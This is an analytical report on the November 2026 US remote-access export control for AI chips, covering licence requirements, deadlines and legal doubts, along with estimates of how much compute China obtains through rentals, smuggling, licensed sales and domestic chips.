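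This control depends on what the seller knows at the time of the transaction. If the data centre answered fully and honestly, then signed a Chinese customer a year later, the seller would not have broken this control, provided it had given the buyer the required warning about later changes of use.

BIS can also require a licence regardless of what a company knows, by telling it, individually or through a change to the regulations, that particular exports need one. BIS will consider applications under § 744.24 case by case, and exporters cannot use the licence exceptions that apply to some other goods.

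### Chips already in the data centre

For chips already installed, the rule depends on the definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change of end use within one foreign country. Suppose the data centre in Osaka has been renting 400 B200s to a Japanese university and then rents the same chips to a company in Shenzhen. The chips haven't moved, but BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence. The data centre must get that licence, even if it bought the servers second-hand and never dealt with an American exporter.

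This is a large change from 2009, when BIS advised cloud companies that providing computing capacity shipped nothing to the user. WilmerHale doubts whether Congress has given BIS the authority for the whole rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control goods, software and technology, and the new rule seems to go further by regulating a service that foreign companies provide. The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS supported, would have settled the question, but it has not become law.

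The requirements on sellers look less vulnerable to this objection, because BIS has long controlled exports according to what the buyer will do with them. The claim that a data centre "transfers" a server by changing its customer is more open to challenge. A foreign provider could win such a case and still lose access to Nvidia's next chips, which may deter most providers from suing.

BIS gave extra time only to providers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold when it published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November. Indosat would qualify for the extra time if INF Tech is still using the Jakarta cluster. Nscale's Indonesian cluster for Tencent would not, because it is due to open in early 2027.

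A provider that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS did not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. An existing rental might therefore become a violation after 17 February, or the provider might only have trouble buying more American chips. The 90 days seem to cover only services already under way, so an existing customer that wants another thousand chips would probably need a licence before getting them.

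### The exception for recommender systems

A provider does not need a licence under § 744.24 for compute supplied only for a commercial recommender system, software that chooses which videos or products a user sees next. BIS considers these systems less dangerous than large models. The arrangement must also be reported to BIS online.

The exception could be valuable to ByteDance, because TikTok's feed is a recommender system and needs a lot of computing power. But the system may only rank, filter or suggest content, products or services based on users' behaviour and similar information. BIS excludes any system that generates text, images, video or software, even if it also makes recommendations, so a feed that wrote its own summary of each video would not qualify.

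The chips would also have to do no other restricted work. If ByteDance ranked videos on a cluster during the day and trained a chatbot on it at night, the provider would need a licence for the whole arrangement.

A provider may find it hard to check whether a customer is training a chatbot or a recommender model, since it normally sees electricity use and network traffic but not the customer's programs. Both kinds of model need training, so a long, steady load on the chips does not prove that the customer is building a chatbot. An official who receives a claim about how the chips are used should ask what the provider did to confirm it. The loan agreement that obliges Nscale to monitor its Norwegian chips shows that some monitoring is possible.

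### A customer with more than half of the compute

A rental below 12 million TPP can still need a licence under an older control. Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS interprets that phrase to include chips in a data centre where such a company uses more than 50 per cent of the total compute.

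This test has no minimum size, at least as BIS describes it. Suppose a site has 250 B200s and a Chinese customer uses 150 of them. The customer uses 5.4 million TPP, which is less than half the new threshold but 60 per cent of the site's total, so the chips need a licence.

| Use of B200 chips | Chinese share | Aggregate TPP | New control, § 744.24 | 2023 control as BIS reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
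| One customer, 200 at one site and 150 at a linked one, of 1,000 in total | 35% | 12.6 million | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| One customer, 150 of 250 | 60% | 5.4 million | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| Two unrelated customers, 75 each of 250 | 60% | 5.4 million | No licence needed | Unclear |
| One customer, 300 of 700 | 43% | 10.8 million | No licence needed | No licence needed |

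The result depends on what counts as the data centre. In a colocation building where four companies keep servers, a Chinese customer might use all of one company's chips but only a quarter of the building's. BIS refers to the data centre's computing capacity but does not specify which total to use. A prudent provider would calculate the customer's share both ways.

BIS has kept a presumption of denial under the 2023 control for Chinese companies' sites in third countries. If the same policy applies to majority rentals, a Chinese customer renting 150 of 250 chips could be less likely to get approval than one renting 4,000 of 10,000.

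### Whether this was always the law

BIS presented the 50 per cent test as an explanation of existing law. In a passage that Holland & Knight quotes, it wrote that the 2023 control "is not, and has never been limited only to" companies that receive the chips. On this view, the control always applied when a Chinese company was the real purchaser, directly or indirectly, or the main remote user. BIS advised companies that had broken the control to disclose this voluntarily.

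Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments significant but contestable. On BIS's reading, a provider that rented 400 of its 1,000 chips to a Chinese company in 2024 would have broken no rule unless that company was also behind the purchase of the chips. The National Law Review somewhat overstated BIS's position when it ridiculed the idea that renting to China had been illegal all along.

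Some of the best evidence against BIS predates the argument. In May 2025, soon after BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster* concluded that once the repeal was official, no US export control would restrict renting out computing infrastructure. BIS had the next eighteen months to correct that impression. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says a perceived gap in BIS's authority helped persuade the House of Representatives to pass the bill.

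Supporters of the new rule have also described it as closing a gap. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it as a way to close loopholes that China had used for years, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). This suggests that the activity the rule targets was not already illegal, though the evidence is weak because politicians use the word "loophole" loosely.

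The wording gives BIS a reasonable case for some deals. If a provider orders servers only after signing up ByteDance, the chips seem naturally described as "for" ByteDance. The case is much weaker when a provider bought servers for general use and a Chinese company later rented most of them. The exporter could not have known about that customer, and the phrase "for an entity" does not suggest a 50 per cent limit.

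Another difficulty is that the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the strongest chips from § 744.23 to § 742.6 in January 2025, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) describes. A provider accused over a deal from 2025 or 2026 could therefore ask which section contained the words BIS relies on.

A compliance officer reviewing old deals could start by comparing the date of the server order with the date of the lease. Deals are riskiest if the Chinese customer paid for the servers, or signed the lease before the provider ordered them. Disclosing a deal to BIS usually reduces any penalty, but it also means reporting conduct that a court might find was lawful, so a company should take legal advice on each deal.

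### Nvidia's limit on Chinese business

Nvidia had reportedly told its cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49 per cent less than two weeks before the rule came out. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, relayed the Financial Times account on 3 November. The instruction was verbal and applied worldwide, but only to future contracts, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*.

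The Financial Times relied on five people with knowledge of the matter. In a statement quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, Nvidia argued that the United States should want the world's clouds to run on American chips, since otherwise foreign companies would also build the models and applications. This argument supports selling widely, and a 49 per cent cap still leaves plenty of room for Chinese customers.

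Nvidia's cap reportedly covers the share of a provider's business that comes from all its Chinese customers, while BIS's 50 per cent test covers one company's share of a data centre. Neither share measures the amount of compute. A provider with 10,000 B200s that rents 4,000 of them to Chinese companies would stay within Nvidia's cap, but those 4,000 chips total 144 million TPP, 12 times the threshold in § 744.24.

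Since 19 November the cap has probably mattered less for large providers, because they need a licence well before they reach it, but it could still affect small ones. Udinmwen reported that a Singapore provider complained the cap would hurt its business. A provider that broke the cap would risk its supply of chips but would face no legal penalty. Without a written text, it might not know whether Nvidia counts revenue, chips or hours.

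### Licences for particular countries

A separate part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips or servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unusually high. The requirement applies to any quantity and any final user. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

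It also covers movement within each country. The Singapore company in the earlier example ordered 100 servers with eight B200s each, sent half to Malaysia and sold the rest to another firm in Singapore. Since 19 November 2026, it has needed a licence for both the delivery and the sale, and its American supplier has needed one for the original export.

The requirement does not apply if the final recipient or end user has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent, in the United States. Instead, the exporter must report to BIS each month, by the first business day of the following month according to National Law Review. The reports name every party and its parent company, and list the products, their TPP, the quantities and the dates. Over time they could give BIS a fairly detailed record of the chips that American companies hold in the five countries.

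The exemption does not apply to § 744.24. Microsoft could import chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence but would need one to rent 400 B200s there to Alibaba.

For everyone else, BIS will decide case by case, considering national security, the quality of the country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement. A Malaysian buyer's chances will therefore depend partly on its government. Commerce also warned that it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, lower their standing in the export control system or put the companies involved on the Entity List.

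The UAE has its own licence requirement, with an exemption for approved companies such as G42. The data centre control has no exception for particular countries, so G42 would probably still need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company.

### Chip factories

The rule also closes a route by which Chinese companies could have chips made abroad. Since January 2025 BIS has presumed that certain advanced chips are controlled, and foundries have had several ways to rebut the presumption, such as attesting to the features of the finished chip. The case of Sophgo, whose design matched the TSMC chip inside Huawei's processor, shows why BIS distrusts some of these assurances.

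Foundries and packaging companies can no longer use those attestations if the chip's designer, or its ultimate parent, is in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 or in one of the five newly controlled countries. The designer generally has to be on BIS's list of approved designers or meet the conditions for an authorised designer. If it is neither, the foundry now also needs a licence to ship a controlled advanced chip to any destination.

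That last requirement closes the apparent gap that the end of the AI Diffusion Rule had left in places such as Singapore, because the outcome now depends on the designer's status, regardless of the delivery address.

The change also affects some US partners. Holland & Knight warns that chip designers headquartered outside Taiwan and Country Groups A:1 and A:5 cannot become authorised. Israel is in neither group, so an Israeli designer without BIS approval could face immediate delays at its foundry, even if it has no connection with China.

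### Dates that decide a deal

The date of a shipment or rental determines which rules apply to it. BIS's press release is dated 15 November 2026, but the rule took effect on publication, on 19 November.

| Date | What it means |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | BIS's 2023 control takes effect; BIS now reads it as covering majority rentals from this date |
| 19 November 2026 | The remote access rule takes effect, with no extra time for new rentals |
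| 19 December 2026 | Last day to complete qualifying shipments that were already on their way on 19 November |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Providers already serving Chinese companies above the threshold must have a licence |

Greenberg Traurig says the comment period ends on 18 January, exactly 60 days after publication. That day is a federal holiday, which probably explains why Morrison Foerster gives the 19th.

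BIS might still change the threshold, the definition of linked data centres or the wording about supplying models after it reads the comments. The rule applies in the meantime, so a provider cannot wait to see whether it changes.

### First reactions

China objected within a day. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, meaning the use of American law on people outside the United States. The jurisdiction charge has some substance, since BIS now requires a Malaysian company to ask Washington before it rents a server in Malaysia to a Chinese customer. Chinese officials would probably object to the rule even if it applied only to Americans.

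China's commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) noted in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that Presidents Xi and Trump were due to meet within days. The threat is credible because China responded to the Affiliates Rule in 2025 with rare earth controls, and the United States then suspended that rule.

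Chinese companies' reactions are easier to measure. They began moving Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, and bankers began reconsidering Aolani's loan, before BIS could have decided many licence applications. These reactions therefore reflect what companies and lenders expect from the rule, not how BIS has applied it.

Malaysia's trade minister announced the disclosure requirement for data centres the week before the rule appeared, The Vanguard USA reported. Such records could help Malaysian companies win licences, because BIS now considers how well each government controls exports. They might also spare Malaysia some of the penalties that Commerce has threatened.

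In the United States, much of the attention was on who wrote the rule. BIS (2026) announced that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for the agency that issues export controls to make about its own rule. WilmerHale took this as a sign of disagreement within the government. The Chinese state-run Global Times, in *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, cited a Politico report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed the rule through. It also cited a Reuters report that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had accused the Commerce Department of doing too little to keep advanced chips from China.

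The Commerce Department's own agency will decide licence applications. If the department was reluctant to issue the rule, it may also be slow to enforce it or generous with licences. Congress may press it to be stricter, and Morrison Foerster expects closer oversight of chip diversion. Providers that need a licence by 17 February have to plan without knowing how strict the department will be.

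## Estimating how much computing power each route carries

How much the department's strictness matters depends on how much compute Chinese companies rent, and no government has published a count. Think tanks and research groups have built estimates from trade records, company accounts, satellite images and court cases. The estimates differ by a lot, partly because the groups counted different things.

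Most estimates use H100-equivalents, a chip's TPP divided by that of an Nvidia H100. An H200 counts as 1, a B200 as about 2.3, a B300 as about 3.5 and Huawei's Ascend 950 as about a half. Like TPP, the unit doesn't account for memory or software, so it probably overstates what Huawei's chips can do in practice.

### Rented computing power

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter chip controls, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard, which cites Nikkei Asia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the amounts. Chinese companies would rent the equivalent of 1 million H100s out of a total of 4.6 million in 2026 (22 per cent), and 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027 (32 per cent).

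The totals combine Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rentals from foreign cloud services. ServerNews gives a single number for each year, without a range, but the rental share depends as much on the other three routes as on rentals. With rentals at 1 million, their share for 2026 is 29 per cent if the other routes total a third less than the institute estimates, and 17 per cent if they total a third more.

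The 2027 figure calls for more caution, because rentals would have to nearly triple in a year to reach it. The institute made the forecast while urging Washington to restrict foreign cloud services, before the remote access rule existed. The forecast is now best treated as a guess about what would have happened without the rule.

*Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk in November 2026, estimates a lower share for rentals, about a fifth of China's compute, down from more than a third in ChinaTalk's April estimate. Rentals are a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, of the compute that Chinese companies could use to train the most advanced models. If that 1.2 million is all the rented compute, a fifth implies a national total of about 6 million, well above the institute's 4.6 million. In that case, the two estimates nearly agree on the amount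 of rented compute and differ mainly on how much other compute China has.

That agreement shouldn't give us too much confidence, because King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated rentals at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is almost twice the Institute for Progress's estimate of all the compute China has.

The best physical evidence comes from satellite images of data centres. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so an analyst can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, then divide by the power each chip needs to estimate the number of chips. This method does not depend on press reports of each lease. By ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI's data, sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents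 between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor hold about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites with probable Chinese tenants. These figures make a total of around a million H100-equivalents quite plausible.

But satellite images do not show who the tenants are, so ChinaTalk infers this partly from financial accounts. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance.

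The analyst also has to know which chips a data centre contains. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and holds 81,000 H100-equivalents of older Ascend chips. At the power per chip that Humain reported, the same 170 megawatts could run about 73,000 B300s, or about 260,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than three times as much computing power. Analysts are unlikely to mistake the chips at Huawei's own site, but a building in Johor could contain Hopper chips, Blackwell chips or both.

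Two other common sources miss rentals almost completely. Epoch AI keeps a database of who owns AI chips, compiled from company disclosures and analysts' estimates, but most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. Customs records show where the chips went, so a server that ByteDance rents in Johor counts as Malaysian. On that basis, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts about 10 per cent of the compute added worldwide since 2022 in China, including chips made there, and 72 per cent in the United States.

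### Licensed sales

An analyst estimating legal sales to China has to count applications, approvals and deliveries separately. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to send 1.12 million H200s to their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a House disclosure that ChinaTalk cites. BIS returned all the applications without acting on them. If BIS had approved them, the chips would have roughly doubled the compute that China rents.

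Washington had approved nearly 900,000 chips for China itself by November 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. But The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push* (2026) reports that in July, US officials called the number shipped "trivial".

Nvidia later disclosed $2.4 billion in licensed Hopper sales, which allows a rough count of the chips sold. In smuggling cases that Epoch AI collected, manufacturers' prices for H100s come to about $25,000 each. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 chips, roughly a ninth of the approved number. The real number could be higher or lower, since H200s may cost more and some of the chips may have stayed outside the mainland. An estimate that counts all the approved chips as Chinese compute would be too high by about 800,000 H100-equivalents.

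Company filings are less useful for tracking other sales. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025) explains that Nvidia had begun reporting revenue by the customer's billing address instead of the goods' destination. Servers for Malaysia would appear under Singapore if the buyer's Singapore office paid the bill.

### Smuggled chips

Researchers can look for smuggling by comparing two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. Smugglers have to disguise the servers as they leave Malaysia, but buyers have less reason to hide them on arrival because China does not ban the sale of the chips they contain.

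The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with smuggling, but some of it could have an innocent cause, such as goods that crossed Malaysia without entering its export statistics. Customs categories are also broad. Tom's Hardware described Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in March 2025 as $1.87 billion of computer systems, which can include ordinary machines, but a later article described $1.96 billion of trade in the same month as GPUs. Laptops would be an unlikely explanation for the 366 per cent rise over a year, but the total may still include machines other than AI servers.

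Seizures are much smaller. In October 2026 Malaysian customs officers found 30 servers worth about $12 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, which the shipper had declared as electrical components (Associated Press, *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls*, 2026). Officials linked the same group to more than $25 million in seizures across at least five cases (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*). C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 diverted shipments of Nvidia GPUs worth $13.4 million in six months of records, counting only chips that documents named explicitly. Each of these sums is less than 1 per cent of the gap in the Malaysian trade figures, though the amount seized depends mostly on how hard officials look.

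A third method estimates smuggling into China by multiplying the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that existing law makes detailed data hard to collect. Its estimate for 2024, now mainly of historical interest, was 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended the method to 2025. It assumed that there were 20 to 200 sellers that year and that each usually sold about 200 to 12,000 chips.

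Analysts can estimate the number of smuggled chips by dividing reported sales by the resale price. The Financial Times found more than $1 billion in sales of smuggled chips during the roughly three months in 2025 when Washington stopped H20 exports. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 24,000 chips, at roughly $42,000 each. Black market prices can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so dividing by the manufacturer's price would give far too many chips.

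### Working the smuggling estimate by hand

Epoch AI also estimates smuggling from the export side, starting with cases that prosecutors and journalists have reported. The arithmetic is simple enough to repeat:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that anyone detected

The reported cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nine-tenths of that. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about 141,000. The other involves about 111,000 H100-equivalents of chips that Megaspeed imported but Nvidia did not find when it catalogued Megaspeed's sites.

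Epoch AI allows that between half and all of the Supermicro servers may have reached China, and that none of Megaspeed's missing chips may have. If three-quarters of the Supermicro servers and half of Megaspeed's missing chips arrived, adding about 30,000 from the smaller cases gives 191,000. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that the reporting is 80 per cent accurate, which reduces the total to 153,000. Its middle estimate of the detection rate is about 25 per cent, and dividing by 0.25 gives about 610,000.

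Changing one assumption at a time shows which matters most.

| Assumption | Values tried | Result in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of smuggling detected | 80% to 10% | 190,000 to 1.5 million |
| Megaspeed's missing chips that reached China | None to all | 430,000 to 790,000 |
| Accuracy of the reporting | 61% to 94% | 470,000 to 720,000 |
| Supermicro servers that reached China | Half to all | 500,000 to 720,000 |

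Epoch AI runs thousands of random simulations that vary all the inputs to its estimate at once. The export-side median is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the market-side median is about 700,000. Combining them gives 660,000 smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 would be about a third of the compute China had then.

The detection rate matters most and has the least evidence. Epoch AI based it partly on the detection rates for tax evasion, about 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, about 33 per cent. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. That seems reasonable, but nobody knows whether server smugglers get caught as often as tax cheats. Very large schemes may also be easier to notice than small ones, so the amount of undetected smuggling could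 be smaller than the formula's estimate.

The estimate stops at the end of 2025, before the Megaspeed listing and the discovery of the Blackwell rack in Shanghai. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that China had built several large clusters with smuggled hardware, but they fell far short of what its AI companies needed for training.

### Chinese-made chips

Huawei publishes product plans but not full production figures, so Epoch AI estimates its output from the supply of memory. The strongest AI chips need stacks of fast memory beside the processor, and China makes too few of these stacks. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, half with a slower, more plentiful kind of memory. Of the rest, about 430,000 would use foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, 80,000 would depend on newly smuggled memory, and only 240,000 would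 use fast memory made in China.

The total is about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei uses up the old stockpile this year, so output in 2027 will depend much more on Chinese memory factories.

The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites a much lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or about 220,000 to 570,000 H100-equivalents. The two estimates agree closely on American output but differ on Huawei's. A Council on Foreign Relations comparison put Huawei's computing power in 2026 at 4 per cent of Nvidia's, even if Huawei made 2 million chips.

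Whether the share is 1 per cent or 4 hardly matters for the race between Huawei and Nvidia, but it matters a lot for working out what fraction of China's compute is rented, because Huawei's output is one of the largest parts of the total. These figures leave out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head.

### China's total

The estimates for the four routes do not add up to a national total, because they cover different periods.

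| Route | Estimate in H100-equivalents | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Renting abroad | 1 million (Institute for Progress), about 1.2 million (ChinaTalk), 670,000 to 9 million (King) | Capacity available in 2026 |
| Smuggling | 660,000, range 290,000 to 1.6 million (Epoch AI) | All chips to the end of 2025 |
| Licensed H200s | Nearly 900,000 approved, perhaps 100,000 sold | 2026 only |
| Chinese-made chips | 880,000 (Epoch AI), 220,000 to 570,000 (Institute for Progress) | Huawei's output in 2026 |

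They also overlap. Epoch AI counts some of Megaspeed's missing chips as smuggled, but if those chips are running in Malaysia for Alibaba, they should be counted as rentals.

In April 2026, ChinaTalk tried an independent check that started from what Chinese companies do with their compute. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria had added up the supply and counted about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. In the second part, his colleague Nick Corvino worked from demand and estimated that serving all of China's AI users would keep 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. At 55 per cent use, that takes 431,000 chips, and a training cluster adds 128,000. Corvino then assumed that only a fifth of China's stock is working at any moment, so he multiplied the total by five and arrived at 2.8 million.

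The match adds little support to the supply estimate, even though the two did not share their numbers beforehand. Corvino thought that anything from 10 to 30 per cent of the stock might be working. The low end gives 5.6 million and the high end 1.9 million, so almost any supply estimate between those figures would have seemed to agree.

Official Chinese totals look more precise. China had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of September 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). One exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. The market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur had projected 2,576.5 exaflops for the year, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*.

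The difficulty is that the Chinese totals count operations in the simple arithmetic that AI uses, whereas the Top500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, requires longer and more exact numbers. An earlier official total of 1,882 exaflops would shrink to between 120 and 230 on the Top500's standard, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). The official figure of 2,592 exaflops equals about 2.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the usual choice for such totals, or half that if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic. It presumably leaves out servers that Chinese companies rent abroad.

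### What models reveal about the chips that trained them

In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, reported that six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group contain traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Before training begins, software fills a model with random-looking numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. The GPU divides the work of generating the numbers among its processing units, so the number of units affects where each value lands. In an example from Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the first of 48 units fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while the first of 40 fills positions 1, 41 and 81. Hopper chips have 132 units, and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152 depending on the version.

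Training changes most of a model's initial weights but leaves some unchanged, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced those unchanged weights, then tested the clearest result on real hardware. A B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and an H100 reproduced none. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

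DePue's results are strong evidence of which machines created the starting values. A company could have created them on one cluster and trained the model on another, though it would have little reason to. AMD's MI300X can match the Blackwell layouts with about half of its units switched off. DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and thinks it very unlikely for the other five.

The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) points out that his report does not establish where the chips were or how the companies got access to them. The evidence would look the same whether a company rented a cluster in Johor or used a smuggled one in Shanghai. The four companies had not commented on the findings.

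Outside checks are incomplete. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the results, but he does not name them. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình*, as of 14 November his public code covered five sets of weights, but not DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro, and no outside group had repeated all the hardware tests.

The newest models he examined from Alibaba and Tencent matched Hopper chips, even though both companies rent Nvidia hardware abroad, including Blackwell B200s in Tencent's case. The rented Blackwells may have been used to answer users' questions, or to train models whose weights neither company has published. The method works only on open weights, so it can miss a lot of rented compute.

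It is also a poor guide to quantity. DePue estimates that some of the clusters cost $200 million to $300 million at about $70,000 a chip, which implies roughly 2,900 to 4,300 chips, though he is not confident about the numbers. A cluster at the top of that range would hold about 10,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate for rentals.

### Who uses rented chips, and for what

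No public source measures how Chinese customers divide their rented compute between training new models and serving existing ones. Every estimate above counts a cluster that ranks videos for TikTok's users in Brazil as Chinese compute, though such a cluster adds little to what China's laboratories can build. DayOne's accounts show how much a customer pays but not what the customer uses the computing power for.

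There is also no figure for how much rented compute reaches the army or other state bodies, or how much Chinese companies rent inside the United States.

Providers hold much of the missing information, but they rarely name their Chinese clients, according to The Next Web. The reports that BIS receives under the remote access rule's exception for recommender systems should soon show how much rented compute companies claim to use for that purpose.

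## Finding the remaining gaps and choosing a measure

An official can work out which routes the law covers without knowing how much computing power each one carries. The table shows coverage as of early December 2026 under US controls based on the chips' destination, the end user (including the headquarters test and the Entity List) and the end use (including § 744.24, the November control on data centres). "Partly" means a licence rule applies only in some cases, or a court might reject BIS's reading of it.

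| Route | Destination controls | End-user controls | End-use controls | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary buys advanced American chips | Partly | Covered | Partly | Covered |
| A company with hidden Chinese owners buys them | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Renting more than 12 million TPP outside the United States | Partly | Partly | Covered | Covered |
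| Renting less than that outside the United States | Partly | Partly | Uncovered | Partly |
| Renting only for a recommender system outside the United States | Partly | Partly | Uncovered | Partly |
| Renting any amount inside the United States | Uncovered | Uncovered | Uncovered | Uncovered |
| Buying or renting Huawei's chips outside China | Uncovered | Partly | Uncovered | Partly |
| Downloading an open-weight model | Uncovered | Uncovered | Uncovered | Uncovered |
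| Using an American model over the internet | Uncovered | Uncovered | Uncovered | Uncovered |

"Covered" describes the law on paper. BIS can still grant a licence, and a seller can still break the rule.

### Renting inside the United States

The National Law Review (2026) attributes this gap to the wording of the rule. Section 744.24 applies only when chips leave the United States, or when they move or change use abroad, so it does not cover chips that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Texas. Tencent could rent 100,000 chips there without anyone needing an export licence, unless the provider knew it was helping with certain weapons work.

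Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American data centres instead. Some are now reportedly exploring this, which fits his prediction, though nobody has shown that a large amount of computing power has moved.

Washington can easily influence an American provider, as Oracle's cancelled lease with Tencent suggests. But officials have to know about a deal before they can apply pressure, and a domestic rental leaves no export record.

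### Small rentals

A provider outside the United States can rent a Chinese company up to 12 million TPP without a licence under § 744.24, as long as the provider's other Chinese customers do not push the total over the limit. The limit is on speed, so a long rental can still add up to a lot of computing. In 16-bit arithmetic, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second, or about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in a year at full speed. Large training runs rarely get near full speed, and at a plausible 40 per cent the total is just under 10²⁵ operations.

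That is close to a threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities" and places extra duties on its developer (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). So a customer could train a model close to the European threshold in a year without the provider needing a licence, though the model would probably be well behind the best ones. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of closed models only if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which the same cluster would need more than ten years to reach.

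The 333 B200s that fit under the threshold seem more likely to be used to adapt an existing model. Tan thinks INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips, about seven times as many, were enough to fine-tune a leading model (train it further for a particular purpose) but far too few to train a new one.

A customer could also rent small clusters from several providers. This would be a poor way to do one large training run, because BIS counts linked sites together. But unlinked sites can still do separate jobs, such as answering users' questions, and no single provider would know how much computing power the customer had rented in total.

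### Hidden owners and recommender systems

A data centre can apply the rule only if it knows who owns its customers. BIS's presumption of knowledge covers a data centre that won't answer questions, but not a false answer that looks complete. A seller with no reason to doubt such an answer probably lacks the "knowledge" that triggers the licence requirement. Tan points out that shell companies can hide owners and private networks can hide where users log in from. Megaspeed would have passed a check of the company register alone.

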